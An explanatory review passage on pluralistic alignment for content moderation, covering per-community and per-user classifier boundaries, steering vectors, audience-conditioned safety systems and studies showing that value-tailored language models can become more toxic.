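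In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) looked for words that point in opposite directions for different demographic groups. They trained a classifier with separate word weights for each group and correlated the weights of different groups. For toxicity, the average correlation was 0.25 between racial groups and −0.09 between genders. For sentiment, the correlation between women's and men's weights was −0.63.

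A negative correlation between groups' weights may exaggerate how much the groups disagree about whether a word signals toxicity. If the classifier also learns a shared weight for each word, the group weights are only adjustments to it. With a shared weight of 3 and adjustments of +1 and −1, the totals are 4 and 2, so both groups still treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

### One boundary per community or per person

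The most direct remedy is to fit a separate boundary to each community's labels. The mathematics is the same as for SASA, but the data are harder to get. Ko and colleagues' boundary kept improving with more labelled comments, up to about 500,000, and few communities could label that many.

Separate boundaries protect people only from reading harmful text themselves. If a platform shows each community what that community accepts, the majority will still see a coded insult aimed at a minority. Members of the minority won't have to read the insult, but they may have to live with its effect on the people who do.

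*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach, Modular Pluralism, which combines a general model with several smaller models, each trained for one community. Another model merges their answers into one response that presents several views. This suits questions of opinion better than moderation, because a reply that contains an insult is still insulting when it includes other perspectives.

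A boundary for each person sounds even more demanding, but it can need less data if people share most of the structure. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of reward directions from many users' choices and gives each user only a short list of weights. As *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) writes it, user u's reward for a response with embedding e is

reward = eᵀVwᵤ

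where the columns of V are the shared directions and wᵤ holds the user's weights. With an embedding of 4,096 coordinates and five shared directions, a new user needs five numbers instead of 4,096, so a handful of comparisons can be enough.

Suppose the two shared directions are frankness and gentleness, and reply A is 2 units franker than reply B but 1 unit less gentle. A user who weights frankness at 0.8 and gentleness at 0.2 values A over B by 0.8×2 − 0.2×1 = 1.4, which a logistic function turns into an 80% probability of choosing A. For a user with the weights reversed, the difference is −0.4 and the probability is 40%. The method can therefore represent users whose preferences differ in direction, but like other boundaries learned from preferences, it only ranks replies.

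### Steering towards individual preferences

In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Diaconescu (2026) tested personal steering on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. Diaconescu first made a single direction for all users, the difference of means between responses they preferred and those they liked less, and added it to seven middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B while the model wrote.

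He then built a direction for each user as a weighted combination of four shared directions, for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats. One version set the weights from the toxicity of responses the user had disliked, and another learned them from users' choices.

He counted steering as successful if it raised the probability of the response the user had preferred by more than that of the alternative. This would happen half the time by chance.

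| Direction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Shared by all users | 54.3% |
| Personal, learned from choices | 55.3% |
| Personal, from disliked responses | 59.9% |

With 197 examples, each figure has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The best personal direction probably beats chance, but the test can't show that it beats the shared one. Its 59.9% is also the highest of the results at several steering strengths, which biases the comparison slightly in its favour.

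On another measure, the shared direction did best. Diaconescu compared the Perspective scores of the model's response with those of the response the user had preferred. The average gap fell from 0.0215 to 0.0148 with weak steering and to 0.0164 with steering twice as strong, though only the second result was statistically significant. These gaps are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, because most of the responses were hardly toxic to begin with. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about users who disagree over seriously offensive text. Strong steering destroyed the model's fluency, raising perplexity from 7.7 to 48,581.

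An average direction can be wrong for an individual. In one failure, a user wrote that assisted suicide should be illegal and preferred a response that engaged with this view. Steering made the model more cautious and less toxic, which moved it further from what the user wanted.

### Conditioning on a description of the audience

An operator can also keep one model and tell it who the audience is. *PSG-Agent* (2025) does this for individuals. It builds a profile from the user's request and chat history, scores the risk from 0 to 100, and decides whether to allow the request, allow it with safeguards, or refuse it, with or without offering an alternative. It also writes safety rules for that user, which later checks enforce.

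The description has to do more than change how strict the system is. Suppose a list of numbers a describes the reader and the score of a text is

score = w · x + v · a

The term v · a is the same for every text, so it only moves the threshold. But a nut allergy makes a cake recipe risky and leaves tax advice as safe as before. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) makes the same point in general terms: personal risk depends on how a user's attributes interact with the situation. A linear score can include this interaction as

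score = (w + Ma) · x

where the matrix M, learned from data, turns the description into a change of direction. A language model that reads the description and the text together can in principle learn such interactions by itself.

It is unclear how well language models can judge text as members of a particular group would. In a study published in July 2026, Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters how a person with certain attributes would rate a text. For the toxicity task, they tried every combination of eight attributes, including age, race and political affiliation. Mistral agreed most with the human ratings when given two attributes, LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Its weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.323, compared with 0.276 with no attributes. Three other models also did best with one to three attributes, and the fifth did best with none. The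 other four tasks had between five and nine attributes, and using the full set was not the best choice in any of the five tasks.

Part of this pattern comes from how they reported the results. For each number of attributes, they took the best result among all combinations of that size. There are 56 ways to choose three attributes out of eight but only one way to choose all eight, so three had many more chances of a lucky result. Adding even one attribute could still lower agreement substantially. On a politeness task, mentioning the rater's race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

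A demographic label may describe a person's standards poorly. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, grouped raters by values inferred from their earlier judgements. These groups predicted new ratings far better than the same number of demographic groups. This fits the PLURIHARMS result that a person's own ratings were a better guide than their traits, and it suggests that a "community" with its own boundary should be a group of people who judge alike.

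### Accepting only what everyone accepts

For a mixed audience, an operator could allow only text that is on the favourable side of every community's boundary. The more the boundaries differ, the more text this would block that some of the communities find acceptable.

Take text spread evenly in all directions and boundaries that pass through the centre. One boundary leaves half the space. A second at right angles to it leaves a quarter, and each further boundary at right angles to all the others halves what remains. Ten leave 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. If the favourable directions of two communities are θ degrees apart, the share that both accept is

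(180 − θ)/360

The share of the space left is a half when two communities' directions agree completely, a third when they are 60 degrees apart and zero when they are opposed. With ten communities whose directions are all 60 degrees apart, 1/11 of the space (about 9%) is left. Partial agreement helps a great deal, but most of the space is still lost.

Most real text offends nobody, so a rule that allows only what every community accepts would still allow most of it. If each of ten communities rejects 3% of what a model would normally write, between 70% and 97% is acceptable to all of them, depending on how much their objections overlap. The average loss might be small, but some communities would lose more than others. The rule would exclude coded insults, but also friendly posts in a minority's idiom that the majority objects to. Each community could veto how the others speak, and the one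 that objects most would have the most influence. If the communities disagree only about thresholds, the rule adopts the strictest one.

Ko has suggested a similar extension of SASA, but for several values, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, rather than several communities. According to MIT, she described this as "checking the generation's position in multiple subspaces" and expected only marginal overhead. The main expense would be collecting the labels. The added computation would indeed be small, because SASA already has the embedding of each candidate, and another boundary in Llama-2-7b requires only one more dot product of 4,096 numbers per candidate.

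The proposal leaves open how to combine the margins. Suppose candidate A has margins of 3 and −1 for two communities and candidate B has 0.8 for both. Adding the margins favours A, by 2 to 1.6, although the second community rejects it. Adding is also equivalent to using a single boundary in a compromise direction, which defeats the purpose of having two. Taking the lower margin favours B, by 0.8 to −1, and protects both communities, but it again lets either community veto a candidate.

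### When tailoring makes a model more harmful

Adapting a model to people's values can make it more dangerous. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 154 versions of Llama-2-7B to reflect particular sets of values. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, hedonism, security and tradition. Fourteen versions had one value or group of values set to the maximum and the rest to the minimum. The other 140 were trained to match the values of real respondents to the European Social Survey.

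The table shows the share of toxic continuations for 3,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B without further training | 17.0% |
| Trained on general instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% |
| Trained to summarise dialogues (Samsum) | 17.6% |
| Given a value profile in the prompt | 17.7% |
| Trained on a value profile (average of 154) | 30.9% |

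The training texts were arguments about social issues, and Perspective scored only five of more than 8,000 above 0.5, so the models did not learn toxic language by copying it. The kind of harm also varied with the values. Models with high hedonism gave more harmful answers about sex, child abuse and physical harm. Those with a high value for power produced more hate speech but fewer answers that helped with deception or privacy violations. Choi and colleagues point out that several of these links match psychological research on people.

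This is a serious warning, but it doesn't show that adapting to an ordinary user would nearly double toxicity. Choi and colleagues chose the 140 real respondents because their answers were closest to the extreme profiles. Describing the values in the prompt hardly changed toxicity, so the training method may have caused much of the increase. Training a model in the same way on an average person's values would have helped to separate the effect of the method from that of the extreme values.

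The harm was also partly reversible. Choi and colleagues told models to disregard self-direction, the value most closely linked to harmful answers about adult content. The harmfulness score of the value-trained models fell from 4.10 to 2.45 on a scale of 1 to 5. Prompting directly for safety lowered it to 2.87.

Diaconescu warns that anyone who can steer a model away from toxicity can steer it towards toxicity by reversing the sign of the direction. He also warns that people whose models share their prejudices will meet fewer opposing views.

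### Customisation within limits

Researchers who favour tailoring generally don't propose letting users change everything. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, support models that people can adapt to many values "within an acceptable range". Applied to boundaries, this would mean that a text has to satisfy a few constraints shared by all users as well as the user's own. A hedonistic user's settings could allow more swearing, for example, but not material about abusing children. If the shared constraints cover only what nearly everyone rejects, requiring all of them restricts few users.

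This is a good answer to the results from Choi and colleagues, whose models had no such limits. It doesn't settle where the limits should be, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of permitted values can be subjective or arbitrary.

They distinguish three kinds of pluralistic alignment. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model faithfully adopts a specified perspective. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Only the steerable kind closely resembles having separate boundaries for separate communities. The distributional kind could even work against moderation. If 10% of a population would answer a question with an insult, a perfectly distributional model would do so 10% of the time, unless a common limit prevented it.

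Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that anyone claiming success has to state whose preferences they mean. They imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct. A moderation system could likewise pass a test on the general population while misjudging every community in it.

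### Who may speak for a community

Testing each group separately would reveal that error, but somebody has to define the groups and choose their representatives. Smaller groups are more specific but harder to measure. If half of a population finds a text offensive, a random sample of 1,000 people has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If only 20 of them belong to a particular combination of age, gender and religion, the standard error for that group is about 11 points. Wu and Bodhwani warn that dividing people very finely can produce differences that the data do not support.

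Treating a larger group as one community hides disagreement among its members. Chance and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about slurs for their own community, so a boundary fitted to the majority would still override the minority's judgements, which is the problem separate boundaries are supposed to solve. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can flatten people into stereotypes. Asking a language model to answer as a member of the group does not solve this, because demographic prompts are unreliable. The people most willing to label thousands of offensive posts may also not be typical members of the group.

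A community's boundary is therefore easier to defend as a starting point that its members can change. Someone who belongs to two communities with conflicting standards could start with either boundary and correct it with a few judgements, which LoRe's short lists of weights would allow. This works for what a person reads in private, but on a public page one member's correction changes what everyone else sees. The community then needs an accepted way to decide on corrections, such as a vote or an elected panel of moderators.
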